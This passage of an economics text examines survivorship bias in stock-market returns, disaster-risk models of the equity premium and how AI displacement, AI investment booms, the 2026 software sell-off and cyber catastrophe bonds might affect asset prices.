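Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, studied how much this kind of selection can distort returns. In their model, which Goetzmann describes in NBER's *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, a stock market moves up and down at random and disappears if it ever falls to a certain lower bound. Economists see only the markets that never fell that far.

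In a coin-toss version, an index starts at 100 and rises or falls by 20 points each year with equal probability. The expected gain is zero, so on average an investor does no better than by holding cash. The market drops out of the record if the index reaches 40, three falls below the start.

In a fair game like this, the chance of surviving for a very long time is proportional to the index's distance from the bound. After one rise the index is four steps above the bound, and after one fall it is two steps above. A market that rose in its first year is therefore twice as likely to survive as one that fell, so two-thirds of the survivors rose that year. The survivors' average gain that year was 6.7 points, even though the expected gain was zero.

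| Index level | Steps above the bound | Share of survivors that rise next year | Survivors' average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 100 | 3 | 67% | 6.7% |
| 200 | 8 | 56% | 1.3% |
| 300 | 13 | 54% | 0.5% |

The survivors' average gain in points is the square of the yearly move divided by the distance to the bound (at the start, 400/60). A higher bound or larger swings therefore increase the bias. If we compare only survivors, the most volatile markets will seem to have earned the most, even if investors got no reward for taking risk. Brown and his co-authors call this relationship between return and risk spurious.

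The table also shows that survivors do best early on, when they are closest to the bound. Someone who saw only the survivors' records might conclude that high returns tend to be followed by low ones, even though each year's return was an independent coin toss.

Over a century, the bias is much smaller than 6.7 points. About 24 percent of the markets in this example last 100 years, and their average index is then 295, which is growth of only 1.1 percent a year.

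### A yearly chance of total loss

Markets can also end suddenly, as Russia's did. Suppose a market returns 6 percent a year as long as it lasts, but investors have a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything. The expected return is 0.99 × 1.06 − 1, or about 4.9 percent. The market's chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or 37 percent.

Investors in a market that survives the century end up with 339 times their original money. The average across all markets, including those that fail, is 124 times. An economist who studied only the survivors would overstate the expected return by about 1.1 percentage points a year.

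### The American record and the others

Jorion and Goetzmann looked for this bias in share prices from 39 markets, going back to the 1920s (*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, 1999). Between 1921 and 1996, US share prices rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation, more than in any other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8 percent. At those rates, $100 of shares would have grown to about $2,350 in the United States and $180 in the median country. An earlier version of the study, summarized in NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, reported 4.73 percent for the United States and a median of 1.5 percent elsewhere.

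These figures leave out dividends, which made up a large part of returns, especially in the early decades. The median also gives a tiny market the same weight as London. When a market closed for good, Jorion and Goetzmann had to guess how much value its shares had lost, and they assumed 75 percent.

Suppose all 39 markets had the same expected return and a standard deviation of 20 percent a year, and moved independently. Over 75 years, luck alone would typically put the best market about 5 points a year above the median. Real markets tend to move together, which reduces the gap, but a lead of 3.5 points would still be unremarkable. An economist who picks the United States because it did best will therefore overstate what investors there could expect, even if no market ever closed.

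Part of the American lead also comes from the way the study measures returns. A market that gains 50 percent one year and loses 50 percent the next has an average yearly return of zero, but its investors have lost a quarter of their money. Jorion and Goetzmann mostly used compound growth, which includes that loss and so gives volatile markets lower returns than a simple average would.

van Binsbergen, Hua and Wachter (2020), in *Is The United States A Lucky Survivor*, used simple averages instead, included dividends and covered 55 countries between 1920 and 2020. They compared each market's return with its tendency to move with the world market, a standard measure of risk. By this measure, the US return was about what its risk would predict. They note, however, that Jorion and Goetzmann also found an American lead in simple averages.

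### How large can the bias be?

Suppose someone claims that the whole US equity premium of about 6 points is survivorship bias. The example above shows how often markets would have to fail:

| Yearly chance of total loss | Expected return | Overstatement, points | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.5% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 1.1 | 37% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 2.1 | 13% |
| 4% | 1.8% | 4.2 | 1.7% |
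| 6% | −0.4% | 6.4 | 0.2% |

A survivorship bias of about 6 percentage points requires each market to have about a 6 percent chance of being lost every year. At that rate, only one market in 500 would last a century. Even if there had been 100 stock markets in 1900, probably none would have been left by 2000.

Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, generalize the argument. They derive a relationship between a market's chance of survival and the average bias, and conclude that a large bias would require an unrealistically high chance of failure.

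A rough version of their argument works no matter how the markets fail. A failed market can't be worth less than nothing, so if one market in four survives, the survivors can be worth at most four times the average for all markets. Over a century, that adds at most 1.4 percentage points a year to the survivors' returns. In the coin-toss example, slightly fewer than one in four survived, but the survivors were worth only about three times the average because the failed markets still stood at 40 when they dropped out.

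Actual markets have survived far more often than one time in 500. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) includes 21 countries with continuous investment histories in data going back to 1900. Some of these markets survived terrible losses.

A total loss also does little to explain the *premium*, because government debt is usually lost as well. As in Barro's formulas for the end of the world, a chance of losing everything raises the returns on stocks and bills equally as long as both survive, so the gap between them stays the same. Survivorship can explain part of the premium only through events that hurt stocks more than bills.

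### Putting the lost markets back

According to CFA Institute's *What Price Risk*, critics of Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's earlier book, *Triumph of the Optimists*, said it left out Russia and markets that had fared badly, such as Austria. The three responded by adding more countries and calculating a world index without the United States.

Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2006), in *The Worldwide Equity Premium*, found that a world index of stocks from 17 countries earned 4.7 percentage points a year more than US Treasury bills over 106 years. The 2026 yearbook gives real returns since 1900 of 6.6 percent a year for US stocks and 0.5 percent for bills, a gap of about 6 points. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the world index includes the United States, but it suggests that choosing the United States accounts for some of the US premium, though not most of it.

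Stocks also beat bonds and bills in all 21 countries with continuous histories, but this result is less impressive because requiring a continuous history selects for survivors.

The world index now covers 90 countries. Investment Officer, a trade publication, reports that the yearbook's data include total losses in Russia in 1917 and 2022 and in China in 1949. Including these losses lowers the average return only slightly. If a market that makes up 5 percent of the world index goes to zero, an investor holding the index loses 5 percent once. Over 126 years, that lowers the annual return by about 0.04 percentage points.

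The choice of countries matters more in a comparison of today's rich countries with poorer ones. Between 1900 and 2025, developed markets returned 8.5 percent a year in dollars, before inflation, and emerging markets returned 6.9 percent. From 1960 onward, emerging markets returned 10.9 percent a year and developed markets 9.6 percent. The yearbook's figures imply that before 1960 emerging markets returned only about 2.6 percent a year, compared with about 7 percent for developed markets. Data that start in 1960 therefore leave out the period in which emerging markets fell behind.

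Averages can also hide how often long-term investors lose money. Fama and French (2018) found little chance of a loss over 30 years in American data. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021) studied 39 developed countries, with records going back as far as 1841. They drew stretches of past returns at random and joined them into artificial 30-year histories. In about 12 percent of these, a diversified stock portfolio lost value after inflation. This sample, too, is limited to countries that had become developed, so it leaves out the total losses in Russia and China.

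Even after these corrections, the future returns of American stocks remain uncertain. Marsh told Investment Officer that he expects American stocks to do about as well as stocks elsewhere over the next 20 years. He argued that the United States has real strengths, but that at some point share prices fully reflect them.

### Crashes that Americans escaped

Most markets that crash remain in the record, so survivorship in the strict sense is only part of the problem. The United States may also have had fewer crashes than its investors had reason to expect. Van Binsbergen and colleagues estimate how much this raised the premium. They define a crash as a year in which stocks lose more than 30 percent in inflation-adjusted dollars.

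By this definition, the United States had a crash in 5 percent of years. An investor who looked only at American history would use that figure as her estimate of American crash risk. The investor in their model also learns from other countries, because she assumes that all countries' crash risks come from one common distribution, whose shape she has to estimate. Her estimate for any country therefore combines its own record with the international average.

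In the simplest version of the model, the average country has a 9.25 percent risk of a crash each year, and she estimates the risk for the United States at 6.43 percent. She would get about the same estimate by adding 50 years of an average country's experience to the 100 years of American data. The American data contain 5 crashes and the added years would contain between 4 and 5, for a total of between 9 and 10 crashes in 150 years.

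The correction is stronger for countries with short records. Neither Switzerland nor Morocco had a crash in the data, but Morocco's record is much shorter. The investor therefore attributes more of Morocco's success to luck and considers it the riskier country.

When Van Binsbergen and colleagues put these beliefs into a disaster model, the actual US return exceeds the expected one by about 2 points a year, one-third of the historical premium. About half of this comes from luck, meaning crashes that did not happen. The other half comes from learning. As the calm years accumulated, investors became less afraid and paid more for shares, so those who already owned them made a gain they had not expected. (This requires a model in which fear lowers stock prices, which the simple formula usually does not give.)

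A gain from learning can't continue indefinitely. An extra percentage point of return a year for a century means share prices rise about 2.7-fold relative to dividends. To repeat that gain over the next century, investors would have to become much less afraid again.

The estimate of 2 points depends on the assumption that fear of stock-market crashes and fear of consumption disasters follow the same trend, which is hard to check. Returns are also missing for Argentina before 1946 and Brazil before 1953, and markets are more likely to lack data in bad times. If crashes were more common in the missing years, the true crash risk abroad was higher than estimated and the correction for the United States is too small. Where governments severely restricted property rights, as in Germany, France and Japan during the Second World War, the study assumes that investors lost everything. This assumption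 is extreme, but it has little effect on the estimate of crash risk, because any loss above 30 percent counts as one crash.

The published version of the study, *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor* (van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that survivorship explains about one-third of the US premium. This estimate doesn't contradict Li and Xu's argument, because most of the crashes the United States was lucky to avoid would have left its market open.

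### Three explanations for high returns

A high average return in the past may be compensation for disaster risk, or it may be high because the sample is missing a disaster or because we chose to study a market that did well. The two-future economy helps separate these explanations. With a 2 percent yearly chance of a 30 percent fall and θ at 4, stocks earn 1.7 percentage points more than bills on average, even counting losses in disasters. Investors could have expected this compensation for risk beforehand.

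In a century without a disaster, stocks earn 2.3 points more than bills. The additional 0.6 points are the average yearly loss from disasters (a 2 percent chance times a 30 percent loss), which investors happened to avoid. As with the Mexican peso, prices reflected the risk of an event that did not occur in the sample.

Suppose that 40 countries have economies like this one, and that disasters strike them independently. About five of them will get through a century without a disaster. If an economist studies one of the five because its stock market was so successful, she will again find a premium of 2.3 points. The missing disaster and her selection of a successful market account for the same 0.6 points, so we can't count them twice.

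The two explanations don't always overlap. If investors feared a nuclear war that would have struck every country, that disaster is missing from all 40 records, and adding more countries won't help. A market can also outperform others through ordinary good luck, such as an unusually long run of profitable inventions, without having escaped any disaster.

Payment for risk can also overlap with luck. In the study by van Binsbergen and colleagues, American investors early in the century demanded a high return because they feared a crash. As the fear faded, they demanded less, so share prices rose and returns stayed high.

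Only the part of the premium that pays investors for risk would remain in a complete record, and only that part gives them a reason to expect high returns in future. The world premium of 4.7 points comes from a group of countries that includes Germany, Italy and Japan, which suggests that much of the US premium was not due to American luck. But investors may have received the premium for some reason other than bearing disaster risk, such as bearing risks they could not insure against.

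### The countries missing from Barro's list

Barro's count of disasters also has a selection problem. To calculate how often disasters happen, he needed countries with long and nearly continuous GDP figures, but a country is most likely to stop producing such figures during a collapse. Even some countries on his list have gaps in the worst years. Indonesia, for example, has no data for 1942 to 1948, so its recorded fall of 36 percent between 1941 and 1949 may miss the lowest point.

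The 20 richer countries on the list had all joined the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, by the early 1970s. This selection favours countries that recovered from earlier disasters. Barro pointed out in his 2005 paper that the group omits Tsarist Russia and, from an earlier period, the American Confederacy.

He also listed disasters in countries with shorter records. GDP per head fell by 75 percent in Iraq between 1987 and 1991, by 46 percent in Burma between 1938 and 1950, and by 45 percent in Iran between 1976 and 1981. Formerly Communist countries had another 25 falls of at least 15 percent in the 1990s. He could find no stock returns for any of these disasters.

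Leaving such countries out probably makes disasters look rarer and milder than they were, which biases the predicted equity premium downward. The effect could be large, because the premium depends heavily on the worst falls. Adding Iraq to the 35 countries, with a full century of data and this one disaster, would raise the disaster part of the premium from 5.75 to 10.9 points at θ = 4, but by only about 1.3 points at θ = 3.

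The higher figures may still be wrong. Historians may know about a country's collapse but have no GDP data for its calm years. If Barro had added every known disaster without counting those calm years, he would have overstated how often disasters happen.

Omitting these disasters also may not inflate the measured premium of stocks over government bills, because in some of them, such as the Russian Revolution, government debt failed along with stocks. The bias is therefore clearer in estimates of the probability of disaster than in estimates of the premium.

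Iraq and Tsarist Russia may also be poor evidence of the risks that American investors faced. An American in 1900 might reasonably have thought that her country had more in common with Britain than with Russia, but she would have had to judge this from what people knew then. If we leave Russia out because of what happened in 1917, we repeat the mistake of measuring only the markets that survived.

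## An AI boom that leaves most investors poorer

In every disaster so far, either the economy shrank or owners lost their claims on it. AI could instead make most people poorer while the economy grows. If machines take over much of the work that people now do for a living, output may rise sharply while wages fall, and most of the gain may go to the owners of the machines. Economists call this shift of income "displacement." A person who lives mainly on her wages would have to consume less, so an extra dollar would be worth more to her, as in a depression. But investors would still be alive, courts would still enforce contracts, and some companies would make more money than ever.

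### Inventions that nobody can buy in advance

Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, modelled this kind of loss well before the current AI boom. In their model, older and younger generations live side by side. Innovation increases the competition that existing firms and workers face, so the firms lose profits and older workers' skills lose value.

An older worker would like to insure herself against future inventions by buying a stake in them. She can't, because many of the inventors haven't founded a company yet and some haven't been born. The market is incomplete, meaning that no asset on sale insures against this risk. Owning every listed stock doesn't help much, because new firms will take some of their profits from existing firms.

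Existing stocks therefore tend to do badly when older workers do, so investors demand a higher return for holding them. This adds to the equity premium even in an economy that never has a depression. Innovation harms growth stocks, whose prices depend mostly on expected expansion, less than value stocks, which are cheap relative to what the company already owns or earns. Because growth stocks offer some protection, investors should accept a lower return on them, and these stocks have historically earned less.

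Displacement does not show up in total consumption figures, like those in Barro's records, because one generation's gain offsets another's loss. Gârleanu and colleagues instead estimated how much consumption differs between generations, and found support for their model.

### AI stocks as insurance

Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) applies the idea to a sudden, AI-driven jump in output, which Chen calls a singularity. AI agents generated most of the paper. Chen picked the most promising of several AI-written drafts and had agents criticize and revise it in repeated rounds. The agents found made-up data in the opening figure in the first round and were still removing it in the fourth. The results therefore need checking, but the model is simple enough to work through with the pricing rule.

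Suppose ordinary households consume 70 of every 100 units the economy produces, and the owners of private AI capital consume the other 30. A singularity raises the total to 150 but halves the households' share to 35 percent. Households then consume 52.5 units, 25 percent less than before, while the AI owners' consumption more than triples, to 97.5.

With θ at 4, the households' weight on this future is 0.75^(−4), or 3.16. An economist who looked only at total consumption, which rises 50 percent, would calculate a weight of 0.20.

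In Chen's baseline, listed AI companies grow from 15 to 32 percent of the economy. The economy also grows by 50 percent, so their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level. Other companies' share falls from 85 to 68 percent, but their dividends still rise by 20 percent. A dollar of AI dividends becomes $3.20 in a future where households value each dollar at about three times the usual amount.

The table gives Chen's stock prices as multiples of yearly dividends. If there were no chance of a singularity, both kinds of stock would sell for 9.5 times dividends.

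| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI stocks | Other stocks | AI stocks, if 20% of singularities cause extinction | Other stocks, if 20% cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Stocks pay nothing after extinction, so the 20 percent chance of it in the last row lowers the price of AI stocks by 23 percent and the price of other stocks by 10 percent. AI stocks fall further because more of their value depends on what happens after a singularity.

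Households can't all avoid the loss by buying more AI stocks. One household can buy shares from another, but if they all try, they only push up the price. To avoid the loss, they would need stakes in private AI capital, such as founders' shares and companies that haven't yet listed, which Chen assumes they can't buy. If they could, they would keep their 70 percent of the larger economy and consume 105.

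The model assumes that households lose a quarter of their consumption, without deriving it from what they own or earn. All listed stocks together pay 50 percent more after a singularity, so the loss has to come from somewhere else, presumably wages. For a household that gets 80 percent of its income from wages and 20 percent from a broad stock fund, wages would have to fall by 44 percent.

### How much of the price is fear?

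AI stocks would be worth more even without any fear, simply because their dividends might triple. To see how much the fear adds, we can keep Chen's 1 percent yearly chance and the same dividends, leave out extinction, and change only what happens to the household:

| Household consumption after a singularity | Weight | AI stocks | Other stocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 50% | 0.20 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
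| Stays the same | 1 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Falls 25% | 3.16 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

In the first row, the household shares fully in the boom, and AI stocks are worth slightly less than if no boom were possible, because they pay best when everyone is rich and people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. In the middle row, the household values money the same in every future, so only expected profits raise the price of AI stocks. Most of the remaining gap in the last row comes from fear of displacement.

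The ratio is more meaningful than the price levels. The chance of displacement also makes non-AI stocks more expensive, much as fear of disaster did in Barro's model. The real return on bills in this model is about 10 percent, which is far too high. Even non-AI stocks pay more when households are poor, so they earn slightly less than bills on average. This model therefore can't explain the equity premium unless we add another danger that hurts stocks.

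### Faults in Chen's paper

The paper's Proposition 3 is too strong as written. It concerns a household that can block AI development by permanently giving up some of its consumption. According to the proposition, a sufficiently risk-averse household will do this even if AI would benefit the economy as a whole.

The claim needs at least one more condition. If blocking AI cost 30 percent of consumption forever, while displacement could happen only once and would cost 25 percent, no household would block it. The claim is more plausible when blocking costs little. In Chen's example, where blocking costs 1 percent and θ is 10, the household narrowly prefers blocking. With θ at 4, it would let development continue. The calculation also scores extinction at zero and every level of consumption below zero, which makes extinction the best possible outcome.

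Severe displacement creates another problem. Chen considers a singularity that multiplies output by ten but leaves households with one-twentieth of their former share, so their consumption halves. If such a singularity has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring each year, and 5 percent of singularities cause extinction, the model gives AI stocks an infinite price.

The paper attributes the infinite price to a weight of 160,000, but that figure leaves out the growth of the economy. With growth included, consumption only halves, so the weight is 16. The price is infinite because AI dividends would also rise about 21-fold, and this could happen again every year. On average, each year's weighted dividend is then larger than the last, so their sum has no limit. If a singularity could happen only once, the price would be very high but finite, at about 160 times dividends.

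The baseline valuation gap also depends partly on the possibility of repeated singularities. If only one could ever happen, AI stocks would sell for 17.8 times dividends and other stocks for 12.0, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2.0.

These faults make Chen's numbers unreliable estimates of what AI stocks should cost, but the main mechanism doesn't depend on Proposition 3 or on the extreme case. If an AI boom would leave most investors poorer while listed AI companies would pay their shareholders more, then those companies' shares are insurance and should sell at a premium, though extinction risk makes the insurance less valuable.

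Government help for the losers would also give investors less need for AI stocks as insurance. In the extreme case, a 30 percent tax on the AI owners would leave households with 3.5 times their original consumption instead of half of it, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted. Investors who expected such a tax would have little need for the insurance.

### Good news that raises the premium

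Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from what companies are spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter expect $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027. Investment on this scale would lose money unless AI had become much more productive, so they calculate how large the improvement would have to be for the companies to break even.

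They treat the spending of 2022 as normal replacement of equipment that lasts four years, which means the companies owned about $620 billion of it. Suppose productivity is then multiplied by some factor B, so that they want B times as much equipment. Over four years, they have to replace a quarter of the old stock once, buy the additional equipment, and replace a quarter of the larger stock three times. As a multiple of the original stock, that costs

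0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75B = 1.75B − 0.75.

Investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times the original stock, so B is about 2.7.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that there is a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. AI adds 5 percent to GDP if neither boom arrives, 20 percent if one does and 58 percent if both do.

They infer the yearly chance of a boom after 2030 from the stock market. In May 2026, the S&P 500 sold for about 94 times its yearly dividends, a yield of 1.06 percent. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent, dividends must grow by about 7 percent a year to make up the difference. A boom adds 1.7 times the AI sector's current productivity, so a yearly chance of 4 percent produces roughly this growth.

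This estimate is rough, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. The 8 percent includes an equity premium of 5 points, and with a premium of 3 points the yearly chance would be under 3 percent. The method also attributes all dividend growth to AI. Because the 4 percent comes from stock prices, it isn't independent evidence that those prices are right.

Booms raise the equity premium, even though they are good news, because stocks pay most in a boom, when people need the money least. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance each year of a boom that raises both consumption and stock payoffs by 93 percent. On average, this adds 3.7 percentage points a year to the return on stocks. But with θ at 3, the weight on the boom is 1.93^(−3), or 0.14, so investors value that extra payoff at only about 0.5 points. They won't pay for the rest, so the remaining 3.2 points become part of the premium.

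Wachter and Wachter's results for θ = 3 depend on how much of the economy AI makes up:

| AI's share of output | Rise in consumption in a boom | Risk-free rate | Equity premium, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI booms | none | 3.63% | 0.39 |
| 8% | 5% | 3.81% | 0.42 |
| 19% | 13% | 4.00% | 0.55 |
| 39% | 29% | 4.18% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 93% | 4.16% | 3.53 |

The increase of about 3 points in the paper's abstract comes from the last row, a limiting case in which AI is the whole economy. In the other cases the premium rises by 0.6 points or less.

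Chen and the Wachters disagree about AI stocks mainly because they make different assumptions about who gains. The Wachters model everyone as a single household and assume that wages adjust smoothly, so nobody is displaced. Investors are then rich when AI stocks pay off, so they demand a high return for holding them. In Chen's model, investors are poor when AI stocks pay off, so they accept a low return.

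### Fear, profits or over-optimism

Investors may pay a high price for an AI company's shares because they want insurance against displacement, because they expect large profits, or because they overestimate its future profits, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

Interest rates could help distinguish displacement from a boom that investors expect to share. In Chen's baseline, a 1 percent yearly chance of displacement lowers the return on bills by about 2.4 points, because households save to protect themselves. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the chance of a boom raises that return. If news of an AI breakthrough pushed AI stocks up and real interest rates down, that would point towards displacement. A rise in both would suggest that investors expect to share in the boom, whether or not they are right. Many other things move interest rates, so researchers would have to look at short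 periods around AI announcements.

Records of who owns AI stocks would also help test whether people buy them as insurance. If they do, workers whose jobs AI threatens should hold more of them than equally wealthy workers in safer jobs. But a programmer whose job is at risk might instead buy them because she knows and likes the technology.

Many of the workers most at risk own few shares, so their fears may hardly affect prices. The large shareholders who do affect prices might gain from an AI boom. At θ = 4, an investor who expects a boom to make her 20 percent richer gives it a weight of 0.48, while a worker who expects to lose a quarter of her consumption gives it a weight of 3.16. Share prices may then reflect little fear even if most people are afraid, as in a country where foreigners set share prices.

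Returns could eventually help distinguish insurance from the other explanations. In Chen's baseline, AI stocks return about 6 percent a year until the AI boom that investors are insuring against happens, compared with about 10 percent for other stocks. A long run of high returns on AI stocks would therefore be unexpected if the insurance explanation were right. Their prices would jump when fear of displacement increased, but their returns should be low afterwards. Over-optimism would also lead to low returns, but in that case AI companies' profits should fall short of forecasts. A few years of data would settle very little, since the boom might not have happened yet.

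High profits at one company may also depend on over-optimism at another. Chip makers earn money when large technology companies build data centres, even if the data centres turn out to be a mistake. Wachter and Wachter warn that the spending could reflect a bubble, or a race in which every company invests as if it will win. When they repeat their calculation for each company, the productivity gain needed to break even ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

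### The software sell-off of 2026

Software companies sell tools that AI might replace, so their share prices provide some evidence about displacement, though more about firms than households. On 12 January 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which can draft reports and create spreadsheets. The Straits Times' *‘No reasons to own’* (2026) reported that shares in Intuit, which makes tax software, fell 16 percent in a week. A group of companies that sell software by subscription was down 15 percent for the year, while the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, was close to a record high.

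The selling spread in early February, after Anthropic introduced add-ons for legal, financial and marketing work. According to Salkunrakentaja's *Tekoälyn pelko painaa ohjelmistoyhtiöitä* (2026), a Finnish report, Thomson Reuters shares fell more than 15 percent in one day, their largest daily fall ever. Shares in RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, fell 14 percent. Software and services companies in the S&P 500 had lost nearly $950 billion in value since 28 January.

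CNA's *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 software index fell more than 26 percent between late January and its low in April. The index then recovered and by 6 October was up 5 percent for the year, while an index of chip makers was up 87.5 percent.

Investors' main fear was that companies would use AI to build their own software cheaply. *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) also describes a fear that software companies would lose revenue if their customers employed fewer people, because many charge for each user. An office worker with savings in software shares could then lose her job and her savings at the same time, as in the model by Gârleanu and colleagues. Chip shares might protect her.

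The gap between chip and software shares is therefore what we would expect if investors were hedging against displacement, but also if they had simply changed their forecasts of each industry's profits. In January, analysts expected chip companies' profits to grow by 59 percent in 2026, according to The Straits Times. If profits did grow that fast, an 87.5 percent rise in share prices would mean that investors were paying only about 18 percent more for each dollar of profit. The comparison is rough because the forecast and the index cover different groups of companies, but it leaves much less of the rise to be explained by fear of displacement.

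Near-term profit forecasts for software companies hardly changed during the sell-off. In January, analysts expected profits to grow 14 percent in 2026, and at the end of March they expected 13.8 percent, though the two figures come from different data companies. Investors must have been worried about profits in later years, or have wanted a higher return for taking the risk.

Many commentators later decided that investors had overreacted. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the sell-off a "misguided panic". Hindustan Times' *AI Is Disrupting Software Companies* (2026) pointed to the financial strength of Salesforce and Workday even as their shares fell. By October, CNA reported, forecast growth in software profits for 2026 had risen to 20.6 percent.

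But higher profits explain only a small part of the recovery. *AI驱动软件股估值修复 基础设施与网络安全领涨* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial news item, summarizes a research note on 49 software companies from late June to early October. The median share price rose 45 percent. The median price per dollar of expected earnings rose 32 percent, while expected earnings rose only 8 percent. The recovery, like the decline in the winter, came mostly from a change in investors' confidence about the distant future.

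A few good quarters can't show whether the fear was justified. The same note puts the software index at about 25 times earnings, so one year's profits equal only about 4 percent of the share price, and nearly all the rest depends on later years. In the report carried by CNA, Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management said the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data-centre capacity might make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies.

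## An AI-caused disaster that leaves the economy standing

AI could also cause a more familiar kind of disaster. An AI system, or somebody using one, might knock out a country's power grid, payment system or phone and data networks, making people much poorer for a time. Investors would survive, courts would still enforce contracts and money would keep its value, so Barro's formula would apply with little change.

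### What the disaster formula gives

The disaster part of the equity premium is p × b × [(1−b)^(−θ) − 1], where p is the yearly chance of the disaster and b is the fall in consumption. With p at 1 percent and θ at 4, it gives:

| Fall in consumption | Weight on the disaster | Addition to the premium, points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 | 0.01 |
| 15% | 1.92 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 3.16 | 0.54 |
| 40% | 7.72 | 2.69 |

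The 1 percent figure is only an illustration. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* surveys the risks from AI, solar flares, super-volcanoes and pandemics, and rates AI as probably the greatest of the four and the hardest to predict.

A 40 percent fall is 2.7 times as large as a 15 percent fall, but it adds almost 20 times as much to the premium because each dollar that stocks lose also matters more. The extra value of money, which is the weight minus 1, is 6.72 after the larger fall and 0.92 after the smaller one, or 7.3 times as much. Multiplying 2.7 by 7.3 gives the factor of almost 20.

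Most outages would therefore hardly affect the premium. If a blackout halved consumption for two months, people would lose about 8 percent of a year's consumption, and a 1 percent chance of that would add 0.03 percentage points to the premium.

A failure would have to last most of a year to cut a country's consumption for that year by 40 percent, and the country's courts and money might not survive it. As with the Second World War, the formula gives a large premium mainly for disasters in which its assumption of a safe bill is least plausible.

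The formula also treats the loss as permanent, but engineers can repair a grid. If shares sell for 20 times their yearly dividends, losing 40 percent of one year's dividends costs an owner who doesn't sell only 2 percent of her investment. Someone who had to sell during the outage could lose far more, because many other people would need cash at the same time.

Collecting the money could be harder than in an ordinary depression. Shares, government bills and bank deposits are mostly electronic records, so even a bill that keeps its full value is little use to its owner until the payment system works again. While her consumption is halved, a dollar she can spend is worth 16 times as much to her as usual (at θ = 4). An insurance cheque that arrives a year later loses most of that extra value.

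### Which disaster is in the price?

Even if we knew how much of the equity premium came from fear of disaster, we wouldn't know which disaster investors feared. For example, a 2 percent yearly chance of a war that cuts consumption by 30 percent would add 1.9 points to the premium. Adding a 1 percent yearly chance of an AI-caused failure of the same size would raise the total to about 2.8 points, but so would a 3 percent chance of war with no risk from AI.

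Index options don't solve this problem, because a put's payout depends on the level of the index, regardless of why it fell. A solar storm and an AI-assisted attack could black out the same grid and cause the same losses.

Comparing companies is more promising. If courts still work after the disaster, victims can sue the company whose AI caused it, and the government can shut its products down. Suppose the disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and would cut the company's share price by 80 percent and consumption by 15 percent. Shareholders should then demand an extra 0.73 percentage points of return a year to hold the company's shares, about five times the extra return they should demand on the whole market.

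Displacement has the opposite effect on AI shares, since investors who expect AI to take their income may buy the shares as protection. If investors seriously fear both outcomes, the two effects partly cancel, and the share price could look ordinary despite those fears.

Insurance contracts are tied more closely to the cause of a loss because they specify which losses they cover. Outsiders never see a market price for most policies, but insurers also pass some of their risk to investors by selling catastrophe bonds, whose terms often become public.

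### How a cyber catastrophe bond pays

Beazley, a British insurer that sells cover against hacking and computer failures, issued the largest of its cyber catastrophe bonds in December 2025. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*, an entry in a directory of such deals, gives the terms. The bond works like this:

1. A separate company in Bermuda, PoleStar Re, sells $300 million of notes to investors.

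2. PoleStar Re holds the money as collateral, so it is there if Beazley needs it.

3. Investors earn interest on the collateral plus a spread, which is their payment for taking the risk.

4. If a single cyber event costs Beazley more than a set amount before the end of 2028, PoleStar Re pays Beazley a share of the excess out of the collateral. Investors lose that money.

5. If there is no such event, investors get their money back.

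The notes come in three classes, which start paying at different levels of loss. The probabilities are yearly estimates from a risk-modelling firm.

| Class | Size | Beazley's loss in one event | Chance of any payout | Expected loss | Spread | Spread ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140m | $1bn to $1.4bn | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $100m | $600m to $1bn | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
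| C | $60m | $500m to $600m | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

Suppose one event costs Beazley $1.2 billion. The class B and class C investors lose all their money, a total of $160 million. The loss is halfway through the range that class A covers, so the class A investors lose half their money, another $70 million. Beazley receives the combined $230 million.

The bond pays only if a single event causes large enough losses, so it could fail to cover AI-related losses. If AI helped criminals carry out twenty unrelated attacks that cost Beazley $400 million each, Beazley would lose $8 billion and the bond would pay nothing. Beazley would then have a strong reason to argue that the attacks were one event.

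According to the Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, the reinsurer Hannover Re arranged another bond in 2024, worth $13.75 million, that pays according to how long a major US cloud provider's service is down. The length of an outage is a closer measure of infrastructure failure than insured losses are, and nobody has to add up those losses before the bond pays. But neither bond's price shows how much investors fear AI in particular. The outage bond, for example, pays whether the cause is an AI agent, a human hacker or a botched update.

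### What the spread measures

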